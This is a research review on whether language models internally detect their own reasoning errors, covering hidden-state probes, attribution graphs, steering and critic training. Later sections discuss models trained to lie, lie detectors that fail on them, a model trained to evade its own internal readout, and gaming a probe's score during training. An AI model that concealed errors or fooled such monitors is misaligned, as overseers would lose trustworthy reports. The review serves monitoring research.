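Most work on finding errors, such as ProcessBench, looks for the first invalid step. ReProbe scores the validity of individual steps. The first invalid step may differ from the step of no recovery, because a model may repair an invalid step later or get stuck after a valid one. In the cosine solution, for example, the chance of success might stay high after the sign error in step 2 and fall only when the model settles on n = 28.

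An invalid step often does not lead to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into correct solutions and let the model continue. The model bypassed the error without comment in 45.3% of cases, corrected it in 26.9%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran 8 rollouts per step on ProcessBench solutions with four small models. It took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error and compared it with the first actual mistake. On problems that a model rarely solved, the prediction was often too early, because the model failed even from correct steps. On problems that it usually solved, the prediction tended to be slightly late, because the model could still repair the first mistake.

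Rollouts and judge models disagree about the error's position often enough to affect training. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled 860,000 solutions with both methods, which agreed on the position in only about 40% of them. A verifier trained on the rollout labels had an average F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the judge's labels and 56.5 for one trained on 264,000 human-labelled solutions. Rollout labels may be even less suitable for reasoning models. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that these models often go back and correct themselves, so rollouts can label a wrong step as correct.

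Some failed solutions have no obvious wrong step. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of a weak model's failed solutions contained a false equation that could be located, and about half of those had the error in the first step. A solution can fail without a false equation, as when Qwen2.5-3B multiplied a herd's daily milk production by 30 instead of 7.

### Jumps between hidden states

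Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first invalid step by tracking how the hidden states change from one step to the next. They propose that the hidden states move fairly regularly during correct reasoning and jump suddenly at the first error. They average the last layer's hidden states over each step and build two detectors, a "teacher" that requires information about which steps are correct and a "student" that does not.

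The teacher first measures each step's state **h** relative to the correct steps of the same trace, subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. It then looks for directions in which first errors stand out, using the matrix

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

Here μ₀ and C₀ are the average and covariance of the correct states, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of the first errors. The covariance describes how much the states vary in each direction. Suppose the two averages are equal and α is 1. If first errors have a variance of 10 in one direction and correct states have 9, the difference is 1. If the variances in another direction are 5 for first errors and 1 for correct states, the difference is 4, so that direction scores higher even though first errors have half as much variance there.

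The teacher keeps the 16 best directions and measures each step's distance from the centre and from the previous step, along with changes in speed and direction. A small neural network turns these measurements into an error probability. The student is a recurrent network that takes the raw hidden states of the whole trace as input and is trained on both the true labels and the teacher's scores. Each detector's predicted error is the first step that scores above a threshold.

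| Method | ProcessBench, AUROC for steps | ProcessBench, first error found | PRM800K, AUROC for steps | PRM800K, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 68.7% | 0.99 | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% | 1.00 | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% | 0.91 | 68.8% |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.57 | 46.3% | 0.55 | 43.8% |

Alvarez and Baheri write that both detectors outperform the baselines, but on ProcessBench the student found the first error less often than plain uncertainty did. Finding the first error is harder than ranking steps, because a single early false alarm makes the detector pick the wrong step. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 40% of traces with ten correct steps before the error. The student's near-perfect results on PRM800K may be due to where the labelled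 solutions end. If they tend to stop at the first error, a network that reads the whole trace could locate the error by locating the end of the trace.

The teacher's scores are hard to interpret because the teacher uses the labels to prepare its input. Suppose the labels are random and all the states come from the same distribution, with a variance of 1 in each direction. If two steps are labeled "correct", their average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 per direction, while any other step's average squared distance from that mean is 1.5. The "wrong" steps then look unusual only because they did not contribute to the mean. Alvarez and Baheri describe the teacher as an upper bound on what the hidden states reveal and accept that nobody could deploy it. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the teacher's score comes from this label leak.

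The same doubt applies to the teacher's transfer between models. The teacher kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 when it was trained on one of three models (Qwen, Llama or Mistral) and tested on another. The AUROC of the student, which reads raw hidden states, fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. On datasets left out of its training, the student's AUROC was 0.51 to 0.63, and it found only 9.7% of first errors on PRM800K. The teacher did better on three of the four datasets but scored only 0.59 on ProcessBench, slightly below the student.

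### The computation behind a wrong step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model computes a reasoning step instead of looking only at the resulting states. The researchers replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, each with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once. For each step, they traced how strongly input tokens and features influenced the model's output at the end of the step. They represented these influences as connections in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens, features and outputs.

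A classifier then predicts whether the step is valid from general properties of the graph, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they are connected. The training data came from GSM8K, arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not". Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution, because both people and the judge model often disagreed about whether later steps counted as correct.

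The table shows the AUROC when the classifier trained on one task and was tested on another.

| Trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The method beat every baseline on the task it was trained on, and in arithmetic its advantage held for expressions of different lengths. It transferred poorly to other tasks, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of error differ between tasks. A single classifier trained on all three tasks still did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, so these signs do not conflict much.

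False alarms would still be common in arithmetic, where only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of these errors, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In every 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

The advantage over ordinary probes may be exaggerated. Linear probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56 in this study, while the detectors that Sun and colleagues built for Gemma's sums were over 90% accurate on balanced data. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each step, which could hide a signal at a single token. For logic and GSM8K, their best linear probes used layer 0, where the states reflect only which tokens the step contains.

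Part of the signal is already present before the model writes the step. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC was 0.86 for arithmetic and 0.70 for GSM8K. The GSM8K value was the same when they built the graph after the step. The classifier may therefore often detect that the model is about to make a mistake, or that the next step is difficult, rather than that the model has just made a mistake.

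Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to repair two errors. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and got 105. In the graph for this step, a last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication was unusually active. When they set it to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model corrected its answer for −(5 + 4 × 9) from −42 to −41.

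These repairs show that the features influence which operation the model writes next. They are weaker evidence that the model had detected a mistake, because suppressing a multiplication feature should make multiplication less likely in a correct step too.

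## What the experiments have in common and what the gap implies

Zhao and colleagues repaired a wrong step by switching off one feature, but this did not show that the model had detected its mistake. How much the other experiments show depends on what each probe predicts and what the researchers compared it with. The table lists seven of these experiments, with the baseline's AUROC in brackets where the researchers measured it.

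| Experiment | Whose error | What the probe predicts | Stated judgment | Strongest baseline without hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The model's own sums | Whether the next digit will be wrong | None | Guessing |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's own intermediate answers | Whether the answer is right | None | A fixed number of answers, for early stopping only |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's own solutions | Whether the final answer is wrong | Confidence from 1 to 5 | Agreement among five solutions (0.82) |
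| Goel and colleagues | Planted in the prompt | Whether the prompt contains a planted error | Hedging, and confidence from 0 to 10 | Uncertainty in the reply (0.57–0.69) |
| Phan and colleagues | Planted in the reasoning | Whether the run contained a planted error | Correction in the trace | None |
| Villuri and colleagues | Invalid conclusions written for the test | Whether the conclusion follows | YES or NO | Answer margin (0.89) |
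| Subhnil and colleagues | The model's own long traces | Whether the final answer is right | None | Eleven text features (0.77–0.78) |

Of the seven experiments, only those by Yuan and colleagues and by Villuri and colleagues asked the model to judge what the probe predicts. Three others asked for no judgment, so their results cannot show whether the models would have reported the errors if asked. None of the seven compares its probe with a full written critique of the same solution. Villuri and colleagues came closest by letting Qwen3-0.6B reason before answering, which made it as accurate as the probe.

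The probe's lead also tends to be smaller where the baseline is stronger. It is 0.03 to 0.04 over the text features and 0.08 over the answer margin, but 0.13 over agreement among samples and about 0.3 or more over uncertainty in the reply. The tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but the largest leads would probably shrink against better baselines.

### Why steering helped in one study and failed in another

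Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy on ordinary problems by at most 4 points by subtracting their probe's direction, while the critique vector of Phan and colleagues raised recovery from planted errors by about 13 points in one model. These results conflict less than they seem to, because only the second was measured on problems with a planted error.

Phan and colleagues also steered their models on ordinary problems, with much smaller effects. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. The gains on AIME amount to one or two problems out of 30. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the same model solved 96% of GSM8K in another of the paper's tests.

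Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector computed from arithmetic slips helps little when an error comes from missing knowledge. A model that detects a possible error in 3 + 4 = 6 can redo the addition, but detecting an error doesn't give the model a method it lacks.

The two teams also calculated their vectors differently. Phan and colleagues took the average difference between two kinds of run on the same questions. Yuan and colleagues used the weights of a probe trained to separate two groups of examples, and those weights need not point from one group's average to the other's.

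Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 2 higher for wrong solutions than for right ones, and another averages 1 higher. If both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear probe has weights in the ratio 2 to −1. Subtracting this direction from a wrong solution's state lowers the first number but raises the second, which was already too high. A probe can therefore be accurate and still give a poor steering direction.

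Neither group tried the other's vector, so how much this matters is unknown. A direct test would be to steer one model with each vector and score it on both ordinary problems and ProcessBench.

### Why planted errors are easier to detect

Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted errors with an AUROC of at least 0.985, while Subhnil and colleagues' probe for natural failures reached 0.81. This may be because models detect planted errors more readily than their own, but the experiments also differ in several other ways.

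Goel and colleagues compared prompts with the same problem and nearly identical text, using an exact label. Much of the signal they found was also available from the digits in the prompt. Subhnil and colleagues instead compared long traces on different problems, using a label that covered only the final answer.

Natural errors can sometimes be detected accurately. Sun and colleagues' detectors were up to 95% accurate on balanced sets of sums that Gemma had computed itself. A program could label every sum, and the probe used the model's internal state just before the digit that was usually wrong. Exact labels and a well-chosen token may therefore matter as much as whether the model made the mistake itself.

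There is still reason to expect a weaker signal for natural errors, because a model that can use an error signal while it writes will avoid some of the mistakes that produce one. Suppose a model is about to make 100 mistakes, has a usable signal for 80 of them and avoids 70 of those 80. Of the 30 mistakes it still makes, only 10 come with a signal. Planted errors are not filtered this way, because the model has no chance to avoid them.

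Researchers could measure the effect by taking solutions in which people have marked the first natural error, inserting a different error at the same step, and testing the same probe on both versions.

### Four requirements for a belief

Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear probe can predict this from its hidden states, and as expressing that knowledge to the degree that its answers reveal it. The definition is precise but easy to meet. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a probe on the averaged states of layer 0 detected planted errors with an AUROC of about 0.91. By this standard, Qwen2.5-3B would largely know about the errors before it had computed anything.

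Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more. They look for an internal mark that distinguishes true claims from false ones and that the model uses to decide what to write. They set four requirements, which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
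- Coherence: the readings fit together logically and stay the same when someone rewords a claim.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the signal works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the signal, as one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

A probe's accuracy is the easiest result to show, but it doesn't establish that the probe detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann retested the probes of Azaria and Mitchell, whose training statements contained no negations. On common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

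A probe trained to detect reasoning errors may instead be detecting something that often occurs alongside them, such as a hard problem, an unfinished solution or an unusual number. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, it may be detecting negation.

Newer lie detectors have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when right and wrong answers came from the same character prompt. This comparison, like one between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, removes whatever the prompt alone contributes to the score.

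A coherent error signal would be equally high for 12 × 4 = 49 and 4 × 12 = 49, and low for the statement that 12 × 4 is not 49. Goel and colleagues' test on new error types does not check this, because it varies the wrong result rather than how the prompt expresses it.

Coherence alone is not enough either. A method called CCS trains a probe without labels, mainly by requiring its probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann object that other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, also meet this condition. When Yuan and colleagues tried CCS on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions, it scored 0.72, while the probe they trained with labels scored 0.95.

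The evidence for uniformity is mixed, since probes transfer between some subjects and reverse between others. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that means "true" for one subject and "false" for another as two ways of reading. By that standard, Orgad and colleagues' transfer scores overstate uniformity because they gave credit for reversed probes. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the uniformity requirement as partly practical. A model could track truth differently for different subjects, but then researchers could not read its beliefs on a subject they had not studied.

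To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model acts as if its belief had changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, this is evidence that the model uses that state.

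The equivalent test for reasoning errors is to push the model's internal state at a wrong step towards "correct" and see whether the model stops fixing the step. The informal experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did roughly this, and the model did stop, but the errors were selected because the model already tended to recheck them. Lee and colleagues also found components that their model needs to confirm a solution, but these may only match a number against the target in the prompt. Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal can be decoded, and leave tests of whether the model uses it to later work.

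### Whether the model knows or only the probe does

Villuri and colleagues' logic problems provide the best case for saying that the model knows. The answer margin comes from the model's own output weights, so a trained probe cannot have supplied the information. Qwen3-0.6B also answered most questions correctly after seeing four worked examples from other problems. If a person got most answers right after seeing how a test worked, we would usually say that the instructions had been the obstacle.

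Bertolazzi and colleagues describe a model that lacked a needed internal connection. Qwen2.5-1.5B could compute that 5 + 8 is 13, but it rejected most of the repeated wrong sums only after the researchers passed its own total to an earlier layer.

A probe is trained on labelled examples and has thousands of numbers to choose from, so it may find a combination that the model never learned to use. Similarly, tree rings let a botanist work out a tree's age, but they aren't evidence that the tree knows its age. The information in a hidden state comes entirely from the text and the model's fixed weights. Extracting it shows that the model's processing preserved the information or made it easier to read, which can happen without any part of the model treating a step as wrong.

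"Knows" seems a fair, if loose, description of Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems, because the model can act on the information under a slightly different prompt. The word fits Yuan and colleagues' first-step signal poorly, since that signal may concern the difficulty of the question. For Goel and colleagues' planted errors, the evidence supports nothing stronger than "encodes."

### Not stating an error and concealing it

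A researcher can establish that a model does not state an error just by reading its output. Showing that the model conceals the error also requires evidence that the model had detected it, that the process producing the text had access to this information, and that something in the model kept it out of the text.

The concealment gap that Yuan and colleagues report would shrink if someone trained a better text classifier, even though the model's behavior would not change. Their other main conclusion is that the signal is like a thermometer, which can measure a fever but cannot cure it. This is also hard to reconcile with concealment, because if nothing in the model acts on the signal, then nothing suppresses it.

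The better-understood failures can be explained without assuming that the models conceal errors. Qwen3-0.6B has a badly placed cutoff, and Qwen2.5-1.5B computes a total too late to compare it with the written one.

Testing for concealment requires models that are known to believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such reasoning models and verified their hidden beliefs in their reasoning traces. The paper compared four lie detectors: two probes, a classifier that uses output probabilities, and a language model that reads the trace. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt led the models to lie.

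On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The trace reader kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were readable in the trace. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Detecting a lie is a different task from detecting a wrong step, but claiming that a model is concealing an error requires the same evidence about what it believes.

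### Judging models by their critiques

A poor critique is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information. If the task allows a yes-or-no answer, evaluators can check the margin between "yes" and "no" or add a few worked examples before concluding that the model cannot distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning.

A corrected cutoff may be less accurate when the prompt is reworded. When Villuri and colleagues applied one prompt's cutoff to a differently worded prompt, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two prompts had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Evaluators therefore need to refit the cutoff for each prompt.

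A critic model should also be judged by the critiques it writes, not by the accuracy of a probe trained on its hidden states. People who rely on the critic see only its critiques, so a critique that misses an error is no more useful to them if a probe could have detected the error.

### Prompting self-correction

Detecting an error is of little use if the model cannot correct it. In experiments by Sun, Goel, Yuan and their colleagues, telling models to look again fixed few errors or none, even with a perfect error detector.

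Removing the faulty text before the model tries again is more promising, but the cut has to come early enough. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a test on failed traces that Qwen3-4B wrote for AIME 2026 problems. The researchers cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces they show, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but its success rate fell sharply at some point in the trace and stayed low.

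Single probes located such points no better than a rule based on length. A simple policy would be to keep an early part of the trace and discard the rest. In Subhnil and colleagues' lost traces, the step of no recovery usually came late, so a cut at the halfway point would usually precede it. Cutting the trace would not help with the capability gaps in their study, which were more common.

### Monitoring traces and activations

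Yuan and colleagues conclude that reading traces is unreliable for safety monitoring because error signals are invisible in the text. Their word-count classifier is too weak a test of the text to support this. Detecting a harmful plan in a trace is also a different task from detecting an arithmetic error.

The silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues report are a better reason for caution. A monitor that read only R1-32B's reasoning about Janet's ducks would predict the answer $20, but the model answered $18. Even a trace that is easy to read can therefore be an unreliable guide to what the model does next.

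Probes may work best as a supplement to reading a model's output. When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the eleven text features, the combination predicted wrong answers better than the text features alone, although the probe by itself only slightly outperformed them. Probes need access to activations, so an outside auditor who has only a model's output cannot use them.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Whereas these tools produce text, the error probes in the table give a score for one property that researchers chose in advance.

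### Training critics on internal signals

Yuan and colleagues expect that closing the gap will require training models to act on their internal error signals, but did not test this. Phan and colleagues suggest using the critique vector as a target when training verifiers, but have not tried it either.

One could train a critic to report an error whenever a probe detects one, but the critic would also learn the probe's shortcuts. If the probe mostly detects difficulty, the critic will learn to object to sound solutions to hard problems and approve bad solutions to easy ones. Probes that can distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem would be safer to use for training.

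Rewarding a model for a low error score from a probe is riskier, because the model can lower the score by changing its hidden states without making fewer mistakes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model that researchers trained to evade their own internal readout. Developers who train on a probe's score would therefore need a separate check, such as a set of natural errors labelled by people and kept out of the training.
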